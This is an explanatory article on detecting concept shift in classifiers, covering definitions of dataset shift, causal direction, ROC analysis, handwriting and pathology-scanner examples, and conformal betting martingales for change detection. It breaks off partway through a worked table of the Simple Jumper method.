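# Detecting concept shift in a classifier: testing whether a class has started to look different

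## What does it mean for a class to start looking different?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a finite number of classes. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits takes an image and returns a digit from 0 to 9. The image is the input, X, and the digit that the writer meant is the label, Y. Developers fit the program to examples whose labels they know and then use it on new examples, assuming that both come from the same source. When that assumption fails, the general term is dataset shift. Concept shift is a type of dataset shift in which the inputs belonging to a class start to look different. This can happen when people start to write their 7s differently, or when a new scanner makes every stroke a little thicker.

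The source of the examples is a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and label. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

Here P(Y) is how common each class is, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within a class, for example what 7s look like. P(X) is how often each input turns up, whatever its class, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input, which a classifier is trained to estimate. Both factorisations hold for every joint distribution. Which is more useful depends on which factors are likely to change separately.

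Concept shift is a change in P(X|Y), and label shift is a change in P(Y). *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) defines the terms this way and gives the example of a doctor telling colds, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms. If an epidemic makes one of these diseases more common without changing its symptoms, only label shift has occurred. A new strain of flu with different symptoms is a concept shift. Both shifts can happen at once, as in a winter with more flu and a new strain of it. Covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable) is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The mix of inputs changes, but a given input is as likely to belong to each class as before.

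### A crossbar on a 7

Suppose that a stream contains only 1s and 7s, in equal numbers, and that a classifier can see just one thing about each digit, whether it has a crossbar. Writers put a bar on 20% of their 7s. A stray stroke gives 2% of the 1s something that looks like a bar. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a barred digit is a 7:

P(7|bar) = (0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 0.91

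If 7s make up only 10% of the stream, the probability that a barred digit is a 7 becomes 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.018), or about 0.53. A barred digit was almost certainly a 7 before and is now only slightly more likely to be a 7 than a 1, even though neither digit looks different. If the two digits are equally common again but 20% of the 1s now have a bar, the probability is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50.

| | 7s in the stream | 7s with a bar | 1s with a bar | All digits with a bar | Barred digits that are 7s |
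|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% | 91% |
| Label shift | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 53% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The last column changes in much the same way under both shifts, but working in odds separates the causes. The odds that a barred digit is a 7 equal the odds of a 7 in the stream multiplied by the ratio of the two bar rates, which is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 at the start. Label shift cuts the odds of a 7 in the stream from 1 to 1/9 and leaves the ratio at 10. Concept shift cuts the ratio from 10 to 1 while the odds of a 7 in the stream stay at 1, so a bar no longer gives any information about the digit.

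The two shifts also need different repairs. After a pure label shift, a developer needs only the new class proportions. The developer can keep the old P(X|Y), substitute the new P(Y), and reapply Bayes' rule, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) describe in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. This requires no new images. After the concept shift, this method fails because the old figure for barred 1s is wrong, so someone has to find out again what 1s look like.

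### One term, two meanings

Much of the literature uses "concept shift", or more often "concept drift", for a change in P(Y|X). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does so and also gives "conditional shift" as a synonym. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers currently count any change in P(X,Y) as drift and call it "real" drift if P(Y|X) changes. By that standard, both changes to the crossbar stream are real drift, since P(7|bar) fell each time.

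Some authors also require P(X) to stay the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), on software that models what students know, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) both include this condition. Taken literally, it rules out both crossbar cases, because the share of barred digits fell from 11% to 3.8% in one and rose from 11% to 20% in the other. So 1s acquiring crossbars is a concept shift for Vovk, real drift for a researcher who looks only at P(Y|X), and neither for one who also requires a constant P(X).

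This confusion was already present in 2012, when Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues published *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They collected the definitions then in use and found that authors used one name for different things and different names for the same thing. Concept shift alone had been defined as "changes to the definitions of the classes", as a change in a user's habits over time, and as a change in P(Y|X), with or without a constant P(X). One pair of authors had defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), although the term normally means that P(Y|X) stays the same.

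Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same if the input causes the label, or a change in P(X|Y) while P(Y) stays the same if the label causes the input. Vovk says that he "mostly" follows their terminology. He uses the second definition but drops the condition on P(Y), which matters when monitoring a live stream because class proportions seldom stay constant. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put simultaneous changes in P(X|Y) and P(Y) into a leftover category, which they thought was rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Vovk treats such a change as a concept shift and a label shift occurring together. Adapting a classifier to it may well be as hard as they feared, but detecting that P(X|Y) has changed is a smaller task.

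Terminology differs even among people who work with Vovk's methods. Eliades and Papadopoulos (2021), in *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and keep "concept shift", which they take from Vovk, for a change in P(X|Y). Label shift can move the decision boundaries, the lines at which the best answer switches from one class to another, although they say it does not. In the crossbar stream, the best answer for a barred digit is 7 only while 7s make up more than one in eleven digits; below that it is 1. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, in which raising one class from half of the data to 80% moves the best boundary towards the rarer class. Webb, Lee and colleagues use "concept shift" in a third sense, for the situation in which a model learned from one distribution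 has to work on data from another.

From here on, concept shift means a change in P(X|Y), whether or not P(Y) also changes, except where noted that an author means a change in P(Y|X). This definition has a small technical advantage. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), which defines concept shift as a change in P(Y|X), points out that P(Y|X) has no definite value at an input that never occurs, so the size of the change can be arbitrary if some inputs occur in only one of the two periods. With only a few labels, P(X|Y) has this problem only when a whole class disappears. The better reason for defining concept shift this way is causal.

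### Which way the causes run

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, divided classification problems into two types of domain. In a Y→X domain, the label causes the input. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing, so a program that diagnoses the infection from the fever infers a cause from its effect. In an X→Y domain, the input causes the label. Their example is a golfer who plays if and only if the weather is pleasant and the day is free, so the weather and the golfer's schedule determine whether the day belongs to the class "play".

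Handwritten digits look like a clear case of Y→X. A person intends to write a 7 (Y), the intention moves the hand, and the movement produces the image (X). Schölkopf and colleagues describe the process this way, and Vovk relies on the same account.

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In a Y→X domain, the mechanism is P(X|Y) and the frequencies are P(Y), so the two factors in P(X|Y)P(Y) can change separately. P(Y|X) depends on both and changes whenever either does. In the crossbar stream, for example, P(7|bar) fell when handwriting changed and fell almost as far when it had not.

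Barboza and colleagues make a related complaint about current usage in general, arguing that changes with quite different causes can look alike in P(X,Y) yet call for different responses from a learning algorithm. In one example, doctors tend to give a treatment to their sickest patients. If the patients who arrive become sicker on average, the link between treatment and recovery, P(Y|X), changes even though the mechanism, the treatment's effect on each patient, stays the same.

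All of this depends on getting the direction right, which is a judgement about the world that P(X,Y) alone does not settle. Fraud, for example, has been classified both ways. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who adopt Fawcett and Flach's scheme, treat credit card fraud as an X→Y problem, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Fawcett and Flach treat mobile phone fraud as Y→X because legitimate users and fraudsters each produce their own pattern of calls. The second reading seems more natural for a detector, which has to infer from the calls who made them, but the first is understandable.

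The causal direction is disputed even for digits. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes three views: the label causes the image, the image causes the label, or hidden variables cause both. The second view is plausible if the label is whatever an annotator typed after looking at the image. If the annotator starts reading sloppy 7s as 1s, P(X|Y) changes even though the handwriting hasn't. The causal direction makes no difference to a test, because P(X|Y) is well defined in every case, but it does affect what to investigate after an alarm.

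### Error rates and ROC analysis

Suppose a developer deploys the rule "bar means 7", which classifies a digit as 7 if it has a bar and as 1 if it doesn't. When the classes are equal in size, this is the best rule that uses only the bar. With 7 as the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of 7s classified as 7, which is P(bar|7) = 0.20. The false positive rate is the share of 1s classified as 7, which is P(bar|1) = 0.02.

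Label shift changes neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate. When 7s fall to 10% of the stream, the rule still labels 20% of them correctly and still mistakes 2% of the 1s for 7s. The concept shift raises the false positive rate from 0.02 to 0.20 and leaves the true positive rate at 0.20. The rule now answers 7 equally often for 1s and 7s, so it can't distinguish them. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide to these changes. It rises from 59% to 90% under the label shift and falls from 59% to 50% under the concept shift. The rise comes entirely from the larger share of 1s, and answering 1 every time would also be right for 90% of that stream.

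The same holds for any classifier that isn't changed after deployment. Its true positive rate is the total probability, under P(X|Y = 7), of the inputs it labels 7. Its false positive rate is the total probability of those same inputs under P(X|Y = 1). Neither rate depends on P(Y), so as long as P(X|Y) stays the same, changing the class proportions doesn't affect them.

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis depends on this fact. An ROC graph plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate, with one point for each decision threshold. According to Fawcett and Flach, these graphs are attractive because they separate a classifier's performance from the costs of its errors, and because they stay the same as a class becomes more or less common. A hospital could therefore use another hospital's curve, together with its own proportion of infected patients and its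 own costs, to choose a threshold.

In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) challenged the claim that ROC curves stay the same. They warned against relying on it when the classes depend causally on some of the attributes, or when a class contains causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies may vary at different rates.

The golfer example illustrates their point about causes. If half of all days are pleasant and, independently, half are free, he plays on the quarter that are both. A classifier that uses only the weather predicts "play" on every pleasant day. It catches all the days on which he plays, and its false positive rate is one third, because a third of the days without golf are pleasant but busy. If a good summer makes 80% of days pleasant, he plays on 40% of days by the same rule, and the false positive rate doubles to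 two thirds. Golf can become more common only if the days change, and here that change also alters the mix of days without golf.

This is a covariate shift, since the label still depends on weather and diary as before. It also changes P(X|Y), as covariate shift usually does. A test for changes in P(X|Y) can therefore raise an alarm in an X→Y domain where the concept, in the ordinary sense, has not changed. This is a good reason to confine the discussion of concept shift to Y→X domains, as Vovk does.

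Fawcett and Flach accepted Webb and Ting's point for X→Y domains but denied that it was general. In a Y→X domain, a class can become more common because whatever produces it has become more active. When an infection spreads, for example, its symptoms spread in proportion. Their other example is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with heated vapour. As the heating elements age, they fail more often and more tubes come out with an uneven coating, but the defect looks the same as before. In both cases P(Y) changes, P(X|Y) does not, and the ROC curve still holds. They acknowledged that concept drift can also occur in such domains, because organisms mutate and equipment can fail in new ways. They therefore claimed only that the curve holds under a change in class proportions if the members of each class go on looking the same. This is a sound reply to Webb and Ting on causes, but anyone using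 an ROC curve still has to check whether that condition is met.

They largely agreed with Webb and Ting about subclasses. Legitimate phone customers include businesses, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and each group has its own pattern of calls. If one group grows faster than the others, the distribution of calls within the class "legitimate" changes, and the error rates may change with it. In the crossbar stream, suppose that a fifth of the 7s come from writers who always add a bar and the rest from writers who never do. If the first group's share of the 7s doubles, 40% of 7s have a bar and the true positive rate doubles too, although nobody has changed their handwriting. This is still a concept shift by the definition, because a change in P(X|Y) can come from changes in the members of a class or in the mix of members, and P(X|Y) does not distinguish between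 the two.

Vovk writes that the most obvious use of a test on a stream of data is to help decide when to retrain, and that the changes to worry about most are those that invalidate ROC analysis, which in a Y→X domain means concept shift. The two error rates stay the same if P(X|Y) does, but a change in P(X|Y) does not necessarily change them. For example, if 7s begin to lean to the left, that is a concept shift, but the rule "bar means 7" would go on making the same mistakes at the same rate.

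## What makes a class look different in practice?

Examples of concept shift are easy to find, but few show how much it lowers a classifier's accuracy. Outside the laboratory, class proportions usually change too, so a fall in accuracy could come from either change. The most useful examples are those in which the proportions did not change. In a 1992 US government test of handwriting recognition, the layout of a form kept them steady.

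### Field workers and high school students

The US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the systems then available. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) reports that NIST sent participants training images from forms that 2,100 of the Bureau's permanent field workers had filled in. The test images came from similar forms that 500 high school students had filled in during class. Most participants remarked that the students' characters looked different and were harder to read.

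To measure the difference, Wilkinson and colleagues ran one classifier on characters from about 500 writers in each group. The classifier reduced each image to a short list of numbers and chose the class whose training images were closest. They trained it on about 450 writers from one group, then tested it on the remaining writers from that group and on writers from the other. The table shows the percentage of characters it misclassified.

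| Trained on | Tested on | Digits | Capitals | Lower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field workers | Field workers | 1.7% | 14.2% | 19.6% |
| Field workers | Students | 6.8% | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Students | Students | 3.8% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Students | Field workers | 3.5% | 19.3% | 25.9% |

After training on field workers' digits, the classifier made four times as many mistakes on the students' digits as on those of other field workers. Unfamiliar handwriting accounts for only part of this, because the students' digits were harder anyway, and even a classifier trained on students got 3.8% of them wrong. It is fairer to compare classifiers with different training sets on the same test digits. Training on the other group instead of the same group added 3.0 percentage points of error on the students' digits and 1.8 on the field workers' digits. For letters, it added between 2.9 and 6.3 points.

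Label shift is very unlikely to explain the result for digits. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025), each form called for 13 copies of every digit. The overall error rate is an average of the error rates for the ten digits, weighted by how common each digit is. For a change in the weights alone to quadruple that average, some digit would have to become at least four times as common, which the equal counts on the forms make very unlikely.

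The reason the digits look different is less certain. Before a classifier can read a form, a program called a segmenter has to cut the writing into single characters, and NIST used an older segmenter for the field workers' forms. Each group could have yielded 65,000 digits, but NIST got 53,449 from the field workers and 58,646 from the students. The older program failed mainly on characters that touched or overlapped. If such characters also tend to be hard to read, the field workers' digits look tidy partly because the untidy ones are missing. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that they had not proven that the writers caused the difference. LeCun, in *MNIST handwritten digit database*, is less cautious and attributes the cleaner images to the field workers. Either cause would make this a concept shift, since the images within each class changed, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the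 writers are responsible, the remedy is to include more varied writers, whereas a difference caused by the segmenter calls for running the same one on both sets of forms.

LeCun and his co-workers later used these images to build MNIST, which became a standard collection for testing digit classifiers. They removed the shift by drawing half of the training images and half of the test images from each group. The best accuracy that Wagstaff reports on the MNIST test set, 99.87%, therefore came from a classifier trained on both groups, and it gives little idea of how that classifier would do on images from a third group.

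Wagstaff's experiment shows how hard it is to separate causes, even in data assembled from known parts. She built five-digit US ZIP Codes from NIST digits, taking all the digits in each code from one writer. Her best network misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits. If errors were independent and equally likely for every digit, it should have misread about 4.1% of the codes, but it misread only 3.0%. Wagstaff points to label shift as a likely contributor, because 8s and 9s are scarce in ZIP Codes and some digits are harder to read than others. The mix of writers also changed. Students supplied half of the MNIST test images but make up at most 500 of the 3,579 writers in the larger collection she drew from. In addition, a writer with poor handwriting tends to cause several misreadings in the same code, which leaves more of the other codes free of errors.

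### The same slide on another scanner

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and many now work from scanned images. A laboratory can scan the same slide on several scanners, whereas nobody can have a field worker rewrite a 7 as a student would have written it. Software for scanned slides often relies on a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that turns small patches of an image into lists of numbers. Developers then train a small classifier on those numbers.

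*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 models, 13 of them built for pathology, on tasks such as predicting a tumour's grade. The test images come from 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital, each scanned on five scanners. The patients and diagnoses are the same for every scanner, so P(Y) stays constant and only P(X|Y) changes.

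They found that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a new scanner adds 0.1 to every predicted probability. The patients keep their order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. But if the hospital treats anything above 0.5 as positive, every patient who would have scored between 0.4 and 0.5 is now classified as positive. The true positive rate and the false positive rate can both rise, and a hospital that checked only the AUC after buying a scanner would miss this.

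In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) measured how much the prediction for a single specimen changes between scanners. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and predicted whether each tumour had a mutation in the gene EGFR. For each of 224 test specimens, they divided the standard deviation of the predictions across scanners by the size of the average prediction. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on which of five foundation models they used. Changing the magnification produced a ratio of only 0.12 to 0.17.

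These ratios are hard to translate into diagnoses. The predictions are log-odds, which are close to zero when a classifier is undecided, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large ratio. A few undecided cases could therefore account for much of the average. The more persuasive evidence is that the problem shrank when Carloni and colleagues added a training step that rewards the network for representing two scans of the same specimen similarly. The ratio fell by 8% to 69%, and the AUC rose slightly for all five models.

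Replacing a scanner can cause almost no concept shift or a large one, depending on which scanner replaces which. Thiringer and colleagues could not tell images from two devices of the same model apart by eye, while images from two other scanners differed clearly in colour. *UWarp* (2025) compared one breast cancer model's predictions across five scanners and likewise reports that some pairs of scanners agreed better than others.

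Hospitals differ in more than their scanners. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) includes examples from Camelyon, a benchmark of lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals, in which tissue of the same class is markedly more purple in images from one hospital than in those from another. Staining, tissue preparation and scanning all contribute to the difference, but the images alone don't show how it affects accuracy. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 models for sensitivity to such non-biological differences and found weaknesses in every one. Its benchmark spans 34 medical centres, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). The benchmark covers far more of the variation found in practice than a set of rescanned slides does, but it can't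 isolate the scanner's effect as rescanning can. Patients also differ between hospitals, so when a classifier moves from one to another, P(Y) will often change along with P(X|Y).

### New strains and disguises

Sometimes the thing that produces the inputs changes, as with the new strain of flu in Vovk's example, although he does not measure its effect on a diagnostic program. A single event of this kind can cause both shifts.

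Suppose that a clinic sees 1,000 patients a week, 100 of whom have flu, and that a new strain brings in 100 more. Flu now accounts for 200 of 1,100 patients, so its share rises from 10% to 18%. Half of the flu patients have the new strain. If w is the new strain's share of flu cases, the symptoms within the class follow a mixture:

P(X|flu) = (1 − w) P(X|old strain) + w P(X|new strain)

Here w has gone from 0 to 0.5. If the program recognises 90% of old-strain cases and 60% of new-strain cases, its true positive rate falls from 90% to 75%. The spread of the new strain both raised P(Y = flu) and changed P(X|flu). This casts doubt on the assumption of Schölkopf and colleagues that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. The assumption is more plausible for each strain separately than for a class that combines them.

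Spam and malware differ from all these cases because the classifier can provoke the change. Once a filter can recognise a message, its sender has a reason to reword it. The author of a malicious program can repackage the file so that it looks different but does the same thing. People who send ordinary mail or write legitimate software have no such reason to change it, so the shift mainly affects one class. The shift also tends to cause errors, because a spammer keeps rewording until something gets through. The class proportions are likely to change too, since a sender who has found a wording that works will probably send more of it.

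### How fast, and to how many classes

These changes also differ in speed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, mention a hospital that replaces a scanner, a camera lens that degrades, and users whose questions to a language model evolve. Replacing the scanner changes every image from that day on. The lens degrades gradually, so today's images look almost exactly like last week's but may look quite unlike those taken when the camera was new. Whether a test can detect a gradual change therefore depends heavily on which older examples it uses for comparison. If it keeps adding recent images to that set, it will soon treat slightly blurred images as normal.

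The cause of a shift doesn't determine its speed. If a hospital moves its departments to a new scanner one at a time, the shift is gradual, even though each image comes entirely from the old scanner or the new one. The formula for flu also applies here, with w as the new scanner's share of the images.

A new scanner usually affects every class at once. *SCORPION* (2025) introduced a set of 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five devices. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used this set to study how a scanner changes the numbers a foundation model produces. Each scanner's cloud of points kept a similar shape and mostly moved as a whole, which suggests that all kinds of tissue shift in roughly the same direction. Such a change leaves evidence in nearly every example.

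A change to one class is easier to miss. In the NIST test, for example, crossed 7s were far more common among the students than among the field workers. Kodak, one of the participants, submitted two versions of its system that differed only in that the second was trained on extra crossed 7s. The error rate on the students' digits was 4.74% for the first version and 4.08% for the second. If 7s made up a tenth of the digits and the whole gain came from them, the error rate on 7s fell by 6.6 percentage points. The increase in errors also depends on the classifier. Wilkinson and colleagues remark that neural networks of the kind then in use learned little from patterns that were rare in training, while a method that finds the nearest training image can still match a crossed 7 to one of the few in its training set.

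The overall error rate changes by 0.66 points, while the error rate on the 7s changes by ten times as much. The rate on the 7s is measured on a tenth of the data, but that makes it only about three times as noisy, so the change is easier to detect by monitoring the 7s alone. But nobody knows in advance which digit to monitor, and monitoring all ten separately gives ten chances of a false alarm.

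## How can a stream of examples be tested for change by betting?

Testing one digit repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing ten digits once does. Suppose a developer runs an ordinary statistical test every evening, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent and the data never change, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 evenings is 63%.

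A betting test avoids this. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets, example by example, that the stream is changing. If there has been no change, the bets are fair and the bettor is unlikely ever to get rich, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. For this to work, the bettor must bet on something whose odds are the same for every unchanged stream, whatever the images look like.

### The hypothesis of no change

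The null hypothesis, the claim that the test could refute, is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable. If the crossbar stream is exchangeable, a barred digit followed by two plain digits is as probable as two plain digits followed by a barred digit. If 1s acquire crossbars halfway through the stream, it is no longer exchangeable, because orderings with most of the bars in the second half become more probable than the same orderings reversed.

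Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent data, such as cards dealt from a shuffled pack, where an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. For an endless stream the difference hardly matters. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) cites a theorem of de Finetti, which says that any endless exchangeable stream behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every example from it independently. Shuffling a finite dataset makes it exchangeable whatever it contains, so researchers can run a test on a shuffled copy to see how it behaves when there is no change to detect.

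### From an image to a number between 0 and 1

The test first gives each example a conformity score, which measures how well it fits with the others. Vovk uses the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour. Fedorova and colleagues divide the distance to the nearest image with the same label by the distance to the nearest image with a different label, so a 7 that is close to a 1 and far from every other 7 gets a high score. Both scores are higher for stranger examples, which only reverses the ranking.

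The score has to treat the examples symmetrically, so reordering them leaves each example's score unchanged. The distance to the nearest image meets this condition, but the distance to the previous image does not. A neural network that keeps learning as examples arrive usually fails it too, because what it has learned depends on their order. One solution, used in *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021), is to train the network on separate data and then stop training it, so that each score depends only on the example itself.

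The score only has to be symmetric. A score that gives every example the same number is valid but can't detect any change. The choice of score therefore affects how well the test detects changes, but not its protection against false alarms.

When the nth example arrives, the test computes the scores α₁, …, αₙ of all n examples and ranks the newest one among them. The result is a conformal p-value:

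pₙ = (#{i : αᵢ < αₙ} + θₙ × #{i : αᵢ = αₙ}) / n

Here # means "the number of", i runs from 1 to n, and θₙ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Suppose 100 examples have arrived, eight of them have lower scores than the newest, and no other example ties with it. The newest example counts as tied with itself, so its p-value is (8 + θ)/100, a random number between 0.08 and 0.09. Without θ, the p-value could only be a multiple of 0.01.

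If the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds for any kind of data and any symmetric score, so the bettor knows the odds, as the test requires.

### Why the ranks are independent

Under exchangeability, each of the first n examples is equally likely to have arrived last, so the newest is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n. Each rank corresponds to an interval of length 1/n, and θ spreads the p-value evenly over that interval, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1.

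Independence is more surprising, because each example is reused in the comparisons for all later ones. The smallest interesting case has three examples with scores 1, 2 and 3, which can arrive in six equally likely orders.

| Order of arrival | Rank of the second among the first two | Rank of the third among all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
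| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the six combinations of ranks occurs exactly once. The third example is equally likely to rank first, second or third whatever the second example's rank, so the earlier rank doesn't help predict the later one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the general argument. Because the score is symmetric, the p-value at step n + 1 depends on which n examples came before but not on their order. Knowing that p-value, and even which examples the first n were, therefore gives no information about the order in which they arrived. The p-value at step n depends on which of those n examples came last, so it remains uniform whatever the later p-values are.

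The argument holds only if each example joins the comparison set after its turn. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the p-values become dependent if a test compares every new example with the same fixed set. Suppose that, by chance, 60% of ordinary digits score above the median of the fixed set. Then 60% of the p-values will be above one half for as long as the test runs, and a bettor who keeps betting on large p-values can build up great wealth even if the stream never changes. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, use a fixed set to demonstrate their software, so they call the resulting paths illustrative and do not claim the usual guarantee for them.

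The bettor also has to choose each bet from past p-values alone, without looking at the examples. If the first ten digits are unusually sloppy, the eleventh will probably look tidy by comparison. A bettor who saw that the digits were sloppy could profit from this even though nothing had changed. The bettor can't tell this from the ten p-values, which only rank the sloppy digits against one another. In *Betting on Moments*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) cites the stronger result that the capital can never move from its starting value if the bettor sees all the data and the game must be fair under every exchangeable distribution.

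### Capital as evidence

Before each p-value arrives, the bettor chooses a betting function f, and the capital is then multiplied by f(p). The function can't be negative, and its average over the interval from 0 to 1 must be 1. The simplest useful choice is a straight line:

f(p) = 1 + e(p − 0.5)

The bettor bets on small p-values with e = −1, on large ones with e = 1, and not at all with e = 0. If the first three p-values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, a bettor who chose e = −1 has a capital of 1.40 × 1.30 × 1.45, or about 2.64. A bettor who chose e = 1 has 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.23. Neither can go bankrupt, because no single bet can lose more than half of the capital.

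If the p-values are independent and uniform, the bettor's expected capital after the next example equals the present capital. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and when the bets are against conformal p-values, the capital is a conformal test martingale. *Retrain or not retrain* interprets the capital as the amount of evidence found so far against exchangeability.

The typical bettor can lose money even in a fair game. For example, a gain of 40% followed by a loss of 40% leaves 84% of the original capital. With uniform p-values, someone who always bets e = −1 typically loses about 4.4% of the capital per example and has about 0.01 left after 100 examples. The average over all possible streams is still 1, because a few very lucky runs balance the many losing ones.

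Ville's inequality limits how often such luck can occur. If the stream is exchangeable, then for any c above 1,

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

The capital reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, however long the test runs. To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the capital reaches 100. Stopping can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average final capital is at most 1. If the capital reached 100 on more than 1% of streams, those streams alone would bring the average above 1.

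Unlike the nightly tests, betting limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm. A developer can check the capital after every example and raise an alarm the first time it reaches 100, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test remains at most 1%. Ville's inequality holds for any fair game and isn't specific to classifiers. Conformal p-values provide a way to play such a game while reusing every old example in each new comparison, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this reuse does not increase the chance of a false alarm.

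The 1% limit applies to a single bettor. *Retrain or not retrain* describes running three bettors on the same stream, each with a classifier trained on a different part of the data, and raising an alarm when any one of them reaches 100. The limit for the three together is then 3%.

The 1% is also not the probability that a given alarm is false. If a company monitors 1,000 streams, only one of which changes, and the test catches that change, the other 999 can still produce about ten false alarms on average. Most of the alarms could therefore be false even though the guarantee holds for each stream.

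### The first bets

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced this kind of test in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (2003) and tried it on handwritten digits from postal codes. According to Fedorova and colleagues, the early version used power bets, f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one close to 1 roughly halves it. Since nobody knows the best ε in advance, the 2003 paper also averaged the capital over all values of ε, a version called the simple mixture.

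In 2005 Ho used power bets to detect changes in data streams. Ho and Wechsler (2012), in *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream by Testing Exchangeability*, tested the method on artificial streams of 100,000 points with a change every 1,000 points. In most of these streams they changed the rule that assigned labels to points, so they used "concept change" to mean a change in P(Y|X). Almost every alarm followed a real change when the alarm threshold was 100, compared with about 80% when it was 4. Raising the threshold also delayed the alarms, and the test missed more changes when they were gradual.

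All these bets can miss a change that makes examples fit better than before. The early scores gave small p-values to unusual examples, and power bets make money only from small p-values. If tidy writers replace sloppy ones, for instance, the new digits might lie unusually close to their neighbours, and the bettor would lose money on the resulting large p-values.

Fedorova and colleagues removed the limitation by letting the bettor learn where p-values tend to fall. Their plug-in method fits a density, which is a smoothed histogram with a total area of 1, to the past p-values and uses it as the next betting function. If past p-values have clustered around 0.7, the bettor bets that the next one will fall near 0.7. The researchers proved that the capital eventually grows at least as fast as with any fixed betting function, provided that the p-values settle into a stable distribution and the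 estimate converges to it.

That result is about the long run, but a monitor needs to react soon after a change. Nearly all the past p-values then come from before the change, so the estimated density is still almost flat and the bets are small. The simple mixture made more money than the plug-in method on the postal digits, but Fedorova and colleagues found they needed the more flexible bets on a set of satellite images.

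### The Simple Jumper

The Simple Jumper is a cheaper way to bet on both small and large p-values. The bettor divides the capital equally among three accounts. One always bets on small p-values (e = −1), one on large p-values (e = 1), and one never bets (e = 0). Before each bet, the bettor takes a small fraction J of every account, pools it and divides it equally among the three. *Retrain or not retrain* sets J to 0.01 and gives the whole procedure in a few lines, where C(e) is the money in account e, C is the total, and Sₙ is the capital after n examples:

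```
C(−1) = C(0) = C(1) = 1/3
C = 1
for n = 1, 2, ...:
    for e in {−1, 0, 1}:  C(e) = (1 − J) × C(e) + (J/3) × C
    for e in {−1, 0, 1}:  C(e) = C(e) × (1 + e × (pₙ − 0.5))
    Sₙ = C = C(−1) + C(0) + C(1)
```

With the three p-values used earlier, the accounts develop as follows.

| | Account −1 | Account 0 | Account 1 | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
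| After p = 0.10 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
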